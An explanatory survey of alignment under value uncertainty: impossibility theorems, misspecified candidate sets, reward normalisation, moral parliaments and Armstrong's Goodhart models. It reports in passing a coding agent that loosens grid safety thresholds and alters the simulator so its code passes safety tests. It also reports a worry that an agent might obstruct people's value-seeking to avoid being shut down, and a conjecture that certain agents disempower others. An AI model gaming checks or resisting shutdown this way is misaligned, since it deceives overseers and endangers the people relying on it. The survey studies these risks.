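People can also disagree about which ethical theory is correct, and more data on their preferences may not settle the disagreement. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not rank all outcomes in a single order. The argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of welfare.

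One theorem, due to the philosopher Arrhenius, shows that four plausible conditions cannot all hold. Three of them support the following steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. Start with 1,000 people who all have very high welfare, at 100.
2. Raise them to 101 and add a million people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1. This is no worse, since the original people gain and the new lives are worth living.
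3. Give everyone a welfare of 2. If the added group is large enough, this is at least as good, because it removes the inequality and nearly everyone gains.
4. Raise everyone to 3. This is better, because everyone gains.

The fourth population must therefore be better than the first. But the remaining condition requires some population with very high welfare to be at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If the first population is that high-welfare population, the comparisons form a cycle, and any complete ranking breaks at least one condition. Eckersley argues that learning from people doesn't remove the problem, because their judgements will contain the same conflict.

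Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain, and proves how much uncertainty this requires. One option is to let the system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. It must then leave at least two comparisons in the circle undecided. If it left only the comparison between the first and fourth populations undecided, it would still accept every step from the first to the fourth, and those steps together imply that the fourth is better.

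The other option is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the n conditions in the circle, so the system's probabilities of each being broken must add up to at least 1. The largest must therefore be at least 1/n, which is 25% in the example. A candidate set of four equally likely theories, each breaking a different condition, would reach this minimum.

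But if the agent averages the theories' scores, it again has a single ranking, which must violate one of the conditions. Eckersley suggests decision rules that preserve the uncertainty, such as choosing at random among actions that are likely enough to be best, or asking for supervision when no action is clearly best. Some philosophers would rather give up one of the conditions, which would remove the conflict. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a system while experts and the public disagree about it.

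Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful agent that is certain of its open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while an agent with uncertain objectives would disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has a proof.

### When the true valuation is missing

Realisability is the assumption that the true valuation is in the candidate set. To see what can happen without it, suppose the designers of the four plans overlooked a valuation, V4.

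| Plan | V1 | V2 | V3 | Lowest of V1–V3 | V4 | Lowest of V1–V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 68 | 65 | 45 | 45 | 25 | 25 |

The maximin rule is to choose the plan whose lowest score across the candidate valuations is highest. With three candidates, it selects C, which seems certain to be worth 55. If V4 is correct, C is worth only 5 and is the worst of the four plans. If the designers had included V4, the rule would have selected D.

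More evidence won't necessarily correct the omission of the right valuation. A valuation outside the set has a credence of zero, which Bayesian updating can never raise. Demski notes that when the true hypothesis is not in the set (a failure of realisability), an agent's beliefs may keep swinging back and forth as evidence arrives.

An agent can sometimes detect that all its candidates are wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a person who pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table. None of the robot's candidates includes distance from the table. An ordinary Bayesian robot would treat the push as evidence for whichever candidate fits it least badly. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot estimate how well each candidate explains the push, using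 the model

P(push | candidate) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the push under that candidate).

A β of zero means the person pushes at random, and a higher β means the pushes fit the candidate better. The robot estimates β along with the candidate. If β is low for every candidate, the robot learns little from the push. In the earlier study *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), this approach significantly reduced what the robot wrongly learned from irrelevant corrections, while still letting the robot learn from relevant ones.

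The check can fail when a wrong candidate happens to explain what the person does, and Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often with richer candidate sets. In the table, for example, V1 and V4 both rank the plans A, B, D, C, so if someone's true valuation were V4, their choices between any two plans would all fit V1 as well.

The problem would show up if the person were instead asked to choose between B and a coin flip that leads to either A or C. On V4 the coin flip averages 32.5, which beats B's 30, but on V1 it averages 77.5, below B's 90. V1 is the only one of the three original candidates that puts A above B, so someone who prefers both A and the coin flip to B doesn't fit any of them. Bobu and colleagues similarly conclude that a robot may need much more input, and more varied input, before it can tell that something is missing.

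Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, replied that one could guarantee realisability by defining the true valuation as whatever a specified process constructs from human preferences, and by making the set "massive enough" to include every possible result. Demski thinks designers may have to manage without such a large set in practice.

### A weaker condition

The set may not need to include the true valuation. In reply to Demski, a commenter pointed out that it is enough if, whenever the true valuation would veto a plan, at least one candidate in the set would veto it too. Different candidates can veto different plans, and each can be wrong about everything else.

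Suppose the agent rejects any plan that scores below 10 on some candidate. With V1 to V3, it rejects only A. If V4 is correct, it should reject C, but C scores 55 on all three candidates, so the condition fails. Now add a candidate on which C scores 5 and every other plan scores 50. This candidate matches V4 poorly, but with it the agent rejects both A and C, leaving B and D, which score 30 and 25 on V4. The agent loses A, the best plan on V4, but avoids C, the worst.

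This works only if a single candidate can block a plan. If the agent averages the scores, high scores from the other candidates can outweigh a low score from one, as Demski replied. Designers also can't confirm that the condition holds without knowing which plans the true valuation would rule out. The commenter suggests that before carrying out an unusual plan, the agent should try to construct a new valuation that fits all the evidence so far but under which the plan would be a disaster. In the commenter's example, someone caring for a pet alien has an unusual idea that might delight it. Before acting on the idea, they try to think of a way it could kill the alien that is consistent with everything known about the alien.

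### How broad the set should be

A broader set of valuations is more likely to include one that gives a bad plan a low score, but also more likely to include one that does the same to a good plan. If the agent rejects any plan that scores below 30 on some candidate, it keeps C and D when the candidates are V1 to V3, but rejects every plan once V4 is added. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback in their worst-case robot, which avoids unfamiliar lava but would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

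Past mistakes can help determine how wide a range of valuations to include. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that crosses a room of unfamiliar objects. It loses 1 point per turn and 10 points for each object it crushes that people value. If people value one object in six, the robot loses an average of 9 + 10 × 2/6, or about 12.3 points, on a nine-turn route over two objects.

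Suppose the designers first guess that people value one object in twelve. After the robot crushes too many, they revise the guess to one in nine and then one in six, but the correct figure is one in three. A robot that has learned how its designers underestimate can go straight to one in three. Crushing two objects would then lose the robot 6.7 points on average, so it takes a route that risks only one. This works because the designers' error is in a number the robot already tracks. Armstrong is less sure that an agent could represent kinds of uncertainty that people haven't yet thought of.

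In the comments on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai asked whether the agent would keep its broad set forever. If so, it might waste vast resources on values that people could have held but don't. Armstrong agreed that there would be a loss, but thought it could be worth accepting to avoid maximising the wrong valuation, particularly if extra resources bring people diminishing benefits. Wei Dai also worried that the agent might obstruct people's efforts to work out their own values, because people who succeeded might want to shut it down or change its objective.

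### Narrowing the set by asking

An agent that can ask questions can begin with a broad set of valuations and narrow it. A question's value is the expected improvement in the decision that follows. Suppose V1, V2 and V3 have their original credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest credence-weighted average score. Without asking anything, it would choose B, which averages 64.

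The agent could first ask the person to choose between A and B. Only V1 favours A, so there is a 50% chance that the person chooses A and the agent can carry out a plan worth 100. If the person chooses B, the credences of V2 and V3 become 0.6 and 0.4, and D has the highest average, 57. The expected result is 78.5, so the question is worth 14.5 points. If the person chooses B, the agent could then ask about C and D to distinguish V2 from V3, which would raise the average by 4 points, from 57 to 61. If each question takes time worth 5 points to the person, the agent should ask the first and skip the second.

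These figures depend on the answers being accurate and the set of valuations being complete. Someone whose true valuation is V4 would also choose A over B, so an agent whose set omits V4 would wrongly become certain of V1. This would do no harm here, because A is also the best plan on V4, but it could lead the agent to choose a bad plan when new ones become available.

Mindermann and colleagues choose questions by how much they are likely to reveal about the true reward:

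expected information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward were known.

The second term filters out questions whose answers are hard to predict only because people answer them inconsistently. In the flight example, the agent offers two reward functions, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and another that would select an $8 daytime flight. The user chooses the second, which reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. Her original reward could not have revealed this, because it showed only which flight she liked best. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) takes a similar approach, proposing new environments to the designer based on how much the designer's response would reveal.

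In simulations with 20 features, asking users about small sets of reward functions chosen at random led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing the questions for their expected information did better still. The simulated users answered according to the same model that the agent used to interpret them, and their true rewards were in the candidate set. The results therefore show how quickly questions can narrow a set that contains the true reward, but not what happens when the true reward is missing. Expected information is also an imperfect guide to a question's value, since an answer can reveal a lot about the valuations without changing which plan is best.

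*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the interaction between a human and a robot as a game in which both aim to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The best strategies can involve the human teaching and the robot actively learning.

The commenter who proposed the veto condition would have the agent keep asking questions until the remaining valuations recommend the same action or no question can easily tell them apart. If the agent later reached an unfamiliar situation where the valuations disagreed, it would start asking again. Demski objects that an agent will use only limited resources to get answers, so at some point it will stop asking and optimise hard, even though some plausible valuations still conflict.

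Marklund and colleagues offer another reason to keep learning. Their lower bound on the information needed for a safe proxy applies when designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. They expect an agent to do better if its objective can change during operation. The designer can then correct behaviour as it happens, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and may learn what the designer wants from the environment itself. Much less information may be enough if the designer gives feedback once the agent knows which outcomes it can achieve.

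Corrections help only if they come in time. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent manages a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. An engineer who noticed the new thresholds could correct the objective, but one who saw only the outage count and test results might not learn of the problem until a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

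## Putting different valuations on one scale

The table of four plans assumes that a point means the same on V1, V2 and V3, but valuations don't come with a shared unit. Suppose someone's ranking of all the plans, and of all lotteries over them, satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) explains that this ranking fixes the person's valuation except for its unit and zero point. Multiplying every score by ten, or adding 50 to each, doesn't change the ranking, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

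Credence-weighted averages depend on the units in which each valuation is scored. If we multiply the V3 scores by ten, the averages become 53 for A, 100 for B, 154 for C and 143.5 for D. C now has the highest average instead of B, although the ranking under each valuation is unchanged. An agent that averages raw scores will also tend to put its effort into the valuations whose scores are easiest to raise.

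Maximin's choice depends on the valuations' zero points as well as their units. It selects C from the original table, but D if every V3 score is multiplied by ten. It also selects D if 50 is added to every V3 score, even though this raises all four averages equally.

### Normalising by range or by variance

One remedy is to rescale every valuation by a fixed rule before combining them. Range normalisation sets each valuation's worst plan to 0 and its best to 1:

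normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Variance normalisation sets each valuation's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1:

normalised score = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores.

On V1, for instance, the scores run from 55 to 100, so B's 90 becomes 35/45, or 0.78. B's other range-normalised scores are 0.73 and 0.36, and its weighted average is 0.68.

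| Plan | Average of original scores | Average with V3 × 10 | Average after range normalisation | Average after variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | 53 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| B | 64 | 100 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| C | 55 | 154 | 0.45 | −0.28 |
| D | 62.5 | 143.5 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

B wins under both rules, and multiplying V3 by ten no longer makes any difference.

Range normalisation and variance normalisation can disagree when valuations distribute their scores differently. Suppose two valuations each score ten options on a range from 0 to 1. The first gives five options 1 and the other five 0. The second gives one option 1, one option 0 and the remaining eight 0.5. Range normalisation leaves both unchanged. Variance normalisation divides each by its standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the first and 0.22 for the second, so a point on the second gets more than twice the weight of a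 point on the first.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that variance normalisation is right to do this. Their test is "equal say", which means that valuations with equal credence should have equal influence. They imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. If she normalises by range over everything she might ever do, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

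They also offer two formal arguments. One treats the scores of n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A valuation that scores every option equally has no influence, so a valuation's influence can be measured by its distance from the nearest such valuation. With ordinary straight-line distance, this influence is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so valuations with equal variance have equal influence. But if distance means the largest gap on any single option, the same argument supports range normalisation. They concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the correct choice.

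The other argument is based on voting power. A valuation's power is how much a tiny increase in its credence improves the agent's decisions by that valuation's own standard, averaged over the decisions the agent might face. Under assumptions that express ignorance about those decisions, only variance normalisation gives every valuation equal power. If power is instead the chance of changing the decision, regardless of how much the change matters, the rule to use is to equalise the average absolute difference in value between pairs of options.

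Giving theories equal say is open to dispute. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise the objection that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that little is at stake, perhaps the agent should represent its stakes as small. Normalising our table would also discard the assumption that its points are comparable.

### Which plans to normalise over

Under range normalisation, adding a plan E that scores 0 on V1, 10 on V2 and 0 on V3 changes the choice from B to D. Nobody would choose E itself, because it is worse than A on V1 and no better on V2 or V3. But it stretches the range of V1 from 45 points to 100, which shrinks B's normalised advantage over D on that valuation. D then averages 0.80 and B 0.74.

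Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest fixing this by measuring the spread only over the Pareto frontier, which is the set of plans that no other plan beats on at least one valuation while doing at least as well on the rest. That excludes E, so B wins again. The fix wouldn't help if E scored 56 on V3, because E would then be the best plan on V3 and so belong to the frontier. D would win again, even though E would still be far from being chosen.

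Normalising afresh for each decision can also make an agent's choices go round in a circle. With only two plans available, either rule reduces each valuation to a vote for one of them, whatever the size of the gap. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

- The valuation with credence 0.4 ranks three options C, B, A.
- One with credence 0.3 ranks them A, C, B.
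- The other with credence 0.3 ranks them B, A, C.

The agent chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

They prefer to normalise once, over all the options the agent might ever face, weighting each by how likely the agent was at the outset to face it. This removes the circularity and lets a decision matter more on one valuation than on another. Whether to tell a lie, for example, may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a follower of Kant. But the agent must then know roughly where each plan falls among all possible options, which it often won't. They accept this drawback because they are asking which choice is correct, not proposing a procedure that people could easily follow.

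### Normalising rewards in training

Engineers face the same choice when they train a language model on several rewards at once. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. In an example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards supplies about 91% of the variance of the total because its scale is larger, so it largely determines the standard deviation used to scale the whole signal.

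*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within the group of answers before adding them. Suppose one answer earns nothing and another passes two tests, each worth a point. GRPO normalises the totals of 0 and 2 to −0.71 and 0.71, the same values it would give if the better answer had passed only one test. With separate normalisation, the two answers get −1.41 and 1.41, so the model receives a stronger signal for passing both tests.

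But giving every reward the same spread is still a choice of weights, as *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out. Designers may have intended one reward to count for more. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) therefore divides all the components by a single number, which preserves their ratios.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise. If a reward model gives two equally good answers 0.499 and 0.501, normalisation makes them look as different as 0 and 1. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved the quality and diversity of answers when the reward came from a noisy learned model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. A valuation that scores the available plans almost equally has the same problem,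 because normalising by spread magnifies its small differences.

### Comparing ethical theories

When the candidates are ethical theories, a correct common scale may not exist. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by the mean. Quadrupling the population while halving average wellbeing doubles the total, so total utilitarianism favours it and average utilitarianism opposes it. Neither theory provides a way to compare how bad it would be to make this change if average utilitarianism is correct with how bad it would be to reject it if total utilitarianism is correct.

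If we set the scale using a case where the theories agree, the result can depend on which case we choose. In a world with one person, total and average wellbeing are equal. But if we equate the theories there, then in a world of billions almost any decision that affects population size has huge stakes in total terms and tiny ones in average terms. Total utilitarianism would determine nearly every such decision, even for someone who thought it much less likely to be correct. If we instead equate the theories for worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism would determine nearly all of them.

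A theory with enormous stakes can dominate a decision at almost any credence, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has the remaining one-in-a-million credence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories value a life equally, a lie is as bad in expectation as losing about 10⁹⁴ lives, so this person should not lie even to save billions. Range normalisation over the available plans limits fanaticism, because a valuation with one-in-a-million credence can then change the difference between two plans' credence-weighted averages by at most one-millionth.

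Not everyone regards fanaticism as a mistake. Nick Beckstead has argued that, when the uncertainty is about facts, the alternatives also have serious problems. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, summarise the result as showing that every approach is either reckless about tiny chances of huge payoffs, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices.

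Jennifer Rose Carr (2020), in "Normative Uncertainty without Theories", proposes to avoid comparing theories by assigning credences to narrower hypotheses about value rather than to theories. The agent then maximises expected value over those hypotheses. Aboodi (2022), in "Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons", replies that value comparisons can need justification even when they are not between whole theories.

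A small example shows how it can return. Suppose an agent is unsure only how much a hen's suffering matters, and thinks it equally likely to matter a tenth as much as a person's or twice as much. Measured in units of a person's suffering, the hen's averages 1.05, so the agent should help the hen. Measured in units of the hen's suffering, the person's averages 5.25, so the agent should help the person. The agent still has to justify treating one of the two as the fixed unit. Aboodi nevertheless argues that Carr's method can be used in practice.

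### Voting and the moral parliament

Other rules don't need a common unit. The simplest is to follow the valuation with the highest credence, which in our table is V1, so we would choose plan A. The result of this rule depends on how finely we divide the candidates. Newberry and Ord describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so the rule selects egoism.

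The Borda rule uses the full ranking from each valuation. A plan's score on a valuation is the number of plans it beats minus the number that beat it, and the rule weights these scores by credence and adds them up. On V1, A scores 3, B 1, D −1 and C −3. Across all three valuations, D totals 0.6, A and B each total 0, and C totals −0.6, so D wins.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. They require that raising the credence of a theory never make the chosen option worse by that theory's standard. The Borda rule meets this condition, but any rule that always picks the option that beats every other in head-to-head votes, when there is one, can violate it. They set aside the usual worry about voters misreporting their preferences, since the decision-maker already knows how each theory ranks the options. The worry does apply when the valuations come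 from people. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by Stuart Armstrong, notes that any normalisation that selects efficient outcomes is vulnerable to lying unless one valuation dictates the choice.

The Borda rule ignores the size of the gaps between scores. D would still win if its V1 score fell from 68 to 56. Adding a near-copy of an existing plan can also change the winner. If we add a plan that scores one point below A on every valuation, A's total rises to 1.0 while D's stays at 0.6, so A wins. For theories whose gaps are meaningful, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend variance normalisation instead.

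In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and vote believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes always wins. The false belief gives even a majority a reason to bargain with small groups, and the real rule avoids the drawbacks of choosing at random. Bostrom suggests that a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

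In our table, V1 would have 50 delegates, V2 30 and V3 20. If each group voted for its favourite, the delegates would expect a lottery with a 50% chance of A, 30% of D and 20% of C, worth 81.4 on V1, 35.5 on V2 and 24.5 on V3. If the V1 and V2 delegates made a binding deal to vote for B, the lottery they expect would be worth 83, 51 and 27, which is better on all three valuations. B would then win with 80 of the 100 votes. But other bargaining procedures might produce other deals, and Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a family of rules that still needs specifying.

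A theory's number of delegates in the parliament depends only on the agent's credence in it, so a theory that rates every decision as momentous gains no extra influence. But a parliament that takes decisions separately can choose in circles, as in the three-option example, or make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. Considering all the agent's future decisions together would prevent both problems, but it would be too complicated to do in practice.

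### The Nash bargaining product

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined negotiation with a formula from the economics of bargaining. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

(V1 − d₁)^p₁ × (V2 − d₂)^p₂ × (V3 − d₃)^p₃,

where each p is a credence and each d is a baseline, the score that valuation would receive if the parties failed to agree. Only plans at or above every baseline are eligible.

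With all baselines at zero, D scores 68^0.5 × 65^0.3 × 45^0.2, or about 61.8. B scores 55.8, C 55 and A 0, so D wins, and no lottery over the plans does better. Multiplying V3 by ten multiplies every product by 10^0.2, about 1.58, so the choice stays the same. Adding a constant to a valuation also has no effect if its baseline changes by the same amount.

The choice of baseline can decide which plan wins. If each valuation's baseline is its lowest score among the four plans (55, 10 and 0), B wins with 32.6 to D's 25.7, and C, which is worst on V1, drops to zero. If the baseline is instead the lottery in which each valuation's favourite is chosen with a probability equal to that valuation's credence, none of the four plans reaches all three baselines, and only a lottery over plans can. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if talks broke down. Greaves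 and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely compelling baseline.

A fixed baseline does protect the choice from irrelevant plans, because removing a losing plan can't change which product is highest. A baseline set at the worst available score doesn't give this protection. Adding plan E lowers the V1 baseline from 55 to 0 and switches the choice from B to D, as it did under range normalisation.

The product also resists fanaticism better than averaging does, though not completely. If a high-credence theory assigns the baseline a very low value, that theory has a weak bargaining position, and the method can select the option that a theory with 1% credence ranks highest.

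Another cost comes from how one divides up decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between two theories:

| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
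| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If she treats the two decisions separately, choosing by the product means flipping a coin for each, which has an average value of 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one decision, it means choosing the second row, which has a value of 9 under both. Averaging selects the second row either way if the numbers are on a common scale.

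Because maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted sum of logarithms, the rule favours compromise. It may recommend splitting a budget between poverty and animal welfare when a donor is unsure which matters more, whereas averaging would usually put all of it into one. Many donors would welcome that advice, but the rule ranks a weighted coin flip that sends the whole budget to one cause just as highly, since each theory's expected score is the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their giving would accept the coin flip. They tentatively conclude that averaging is better, at least with suitably normalised valuations, and think the strongest reason to disagree is the product's greater resistance to fanaticism.

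## Averaging the valuations by their probability

The averaging rule, also called maximising expected value, turns the candidate set into a single score. It multiplies a plan's score on each valuation by that valuation's credence and adds the results:

average score = p₁ × V1 + p₂ × V2 + p₃ × V3.

The agent carries out the plan with the highest average. With the original credences, that is B, whose average of 64 is just ahead of D's 62.5.

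B is safer than A, but if V3 is correct, B is worth only 20, while D is worth 45. How far the rule hedges depends on the credences. The table below varies the credence in V1 and splits the rest between V2 and V3 in the original ratio of three to two.

| Credence in V1 | Plan with the highest average |
|---|---|
| Above 76% | A |
| 46% to 76% | B |
| Below 46% | D |

If the designers were 80% sure of V1, the agent would carry out A and accept an 8% chance of a result worth nothing.

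### When the rule does not hedge

Stuart Armstrong defends the averaging rule, but also describes a case where it leads to no hedging. A robot moves along a row of three squares, one step per turn. The right reward is either a point for each turn on the left square or a point for each turn on the right square. The robot gives the left reward a probability of 50.1% and the right-square reward 49.9%, and it cannot learn anything more.

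Staying on the left averages 0.501 points per turn, and staying on the right averages 0.499. Going back and forth averages 0.25, because the robot spends half its turns crossing the middle square. So the robot goes left and stays there forever, earning nothing under the right-hand reward because that reward's credence is 0.2 percentage points lower.

Armstrong argues that this policy is fairer than it looks. Suppose someone cares only about the right reward and must choose the robot's rule before learning the credences. If each reward is equally likely to end up with the higher credence, following the likelier one gives this person half a point per turn on average, while going back and forth gives a quarter of a point. The same reasoning applies to someone who cares only about the left reward, so both would accept the averaging rule in advance, although one of them will be disappointed later.

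The agreement depends on that symmetry. If the right reward had only a 20% chance of ending up with the higher credence, the averaging rule would give its supporter 0.2 points per turn, and going back and forth would be better. Armstrong concludes that when people fear the result of averaging, they must know something about their values that the example leaves out.

Telling the agent that its proxy might be wrong may not change its behaviour either. Suppose V1 gives plan A a score of 100, and the designers think that score could be off by 100 points, with either direction equally likely. A's possible values of 0 and 200 then average to 100, the same as its original score. Armstrong shows that the errors cancel in this way whenever they are symmetrical around the proxy.

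Designers often know more than this. If they are confident that maximising the proxy would be worse than some ordinary default worth 90, they can rule out the value of 200. A's average then falls to 0, and the agent looks for a different plan. But it might find one with the same flaw unless the designers also know how the errors on different plans are related.

Some Bayesian calculations even favour uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) examines one for language models trained on human feedback. The calculation treats e^(r/β) as the probability that an answer with reward r is optimal, where β is a constant and the highest possible reward is 0. It then averages that probability over the possible rewards.

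An answer that certainly earns −1 has the same average reward as one that is equally likely to earn 0 or −2. But when β is 1, the uncertain answer's probabilities are 1 and 0.135. These average 0.568, which corresponds to a reward of −0.57. Averaging the probabilities therefore ranks the uncertain answer higher. Designers who want the averaging rule have to average the rewards instead.

### Conditions for trusting the average

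Armstrong thinks people need not be too afraid of over-optimisation if four conditions hold:

- The agent averages the rewards and doesn't just follow the likeliest one. In the robot example these come to the same thing, but in the table of four plans they don't.
- The ideal reward is in the candidate set, and nothing systematically lowers its credence. A learning method that favours simple rewards could do so, because what people want is probably complicated. Armstrong considers this the hardest condition to ensure.
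- The rewards are on a common scale, so that the agent doesn't simply favour those that are easiest to raise.
- If extra amounts of a good are worth less and less, the rewards reflect this.

The last condition can change the robot's behaviour completely. Suppose it has ten turns, can divide them freely and loses no time crossing the middle. Each reward is now the square root of the number of turns on its square. The robot spends x turns on the left to maximise

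0.501 × √x + 0.499 × √(10 − x).

At the best split, moving a little time from one side to the other does not change the average, so 0.501/√x = 0.499/√(10 − x). The turns are therefore divided in proportion to the squares of the credences, about 5.02 on the left and 4.98 on the right. This split averages 2.24, compared with 1.58 for spending all ten turns on the left.

A reward with a low credence still gets little. With credences of 90% and 10%, the less likely reward gets 0.12 turns out of ten and 11% of its maximum score. If each reward were the logarithm of its turns, the turns would be split in proportion to the credences, so the less likely reward would get one turn.

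In Armstrong's own version, returns diminish much more slowly. After n turns on a square, the next is worth 1/(log n + 1). Armstrong states that if the robot also discounts the future, it will return to both squares infinitely often, as long as neither credence is zero. But it may take a long time to switch. With credences of 90% for the left square and 10% for the right, and ignoring discounting and travel, the robot would spend about 3,000 turns on the left before a first turn on the right was worth as much as another on the left.

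Armstrong thinks human values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both. An agent that represents fun and friendship as linear rewards will treat them as interchangeable.

### Protecting things that might matter

An earlier post by Armstrong, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), applies the same idea to a larger problem. People care about 105 variables. The agent knows five of them and knows that the other 100 are in a list of 1,000. It has a budget of 1,000 units, and each variable rises with the square root of the amount invested in it.

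An agent that maximises only the five known variables puts 200 units into each, which raises each to about 14, and ignores everything else. An agent that maximises the expected average of all 105 spreads its budget more widely. Each unknown variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, so it ends up a tenth as high as a known one, and the known variables reach only about 8.

Armstrong then makes some of the unknown variables "stiff", meaning that they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same level. The agent leaves each of these at one four-hundredth the level of a known variable, which would be disastrous if one of them were essential.

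Armstrong's remedy still averages the candidate valuations by their probability, but changes the valuations themselves. If losing any one important thing would ruin an outcome, each candidate valuation should score the outcome by the lowest of its important variables.

With only a few stiff variables, the agent invests mainly in the others and bets that none of the stiff ones matter. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that people care about none of them is about 1.4%, so the agent has to raise every variable. The agent is much more cautious in the second case, although it combines the candidate valuations by the same rule.

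The agent needs the right list of variables and has to know whether people want each one to be high or low. In reply to comments on the post, Armstrong conceded that the model doesn't really handle opponents who exploit the agent's choices, or human values that change over time.

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), also by Armstrong, examines which mistakes in such a model are tolerable. It separates variables that are good to have more of from those that are necessary for anything else to have value, such as the existence of conscious minds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 variables are necessary, but the agent doesn't know which. Losing any one of the 1,000 would reduce the expected value by a tenth. If the true number were 200, the loss would be a fifth, so an agent with the wrong number would still have a strong reason to protect all of them.

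Putting a variable in the wrong category is more dangerous. An agent that treats conscious minds as one good among many may give them up for enough of something else. Leaving a variable out has the same effect.

Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* gives an example of why a list of penalties isn't enough. If a robot takes the quickest route across a room and runs over a baby, its designers might add a penalty of 100 points for hitting babies. The robot then avoids the baby but smashes some vases that people also value. Armstrong suggests that the robot should instead treat the penalty as evidence about what people value, with the baby as one example of the things to avoid. It can then average over different hypotheses about which other objects people value.

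### Compromises and conflicts between rewards

Even linear rewards can lead to a compromise if some option does fairly well on both. Armstrong adds two squares to the robot's world. One gives 0.7 points per turn under the left reward and 0.5 under the right, and the other gives the reverse. In a separate version, the extra squares give 1.5 points under one reward and −0.1 under the other. With the original credences, the options compare as follows.

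| Square | Left reward | Right reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left square | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| Compromise square | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.600 |
| Antagonistic square | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.702 |

The robot chooses the compromise square when it is available, and would keep doing so until its credence in one reward passed 62.5%. In the other version, it chooses the antagonistic square, which is worse under the right reward than doing nothing.

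These cases also differ in how much harm a small error in the credences can do. If the robot's credence in the left reward were half a percentage point lower, it would choose the mirror-image square. If the right reward is the correct one, that switch raises the result per turn from 0.5 to 0.7 in the compromise version and from −0.1 to 1.5 in the antagonistic one. An error of half a percentage point can therefore lose the robot 1.6 points per turn.

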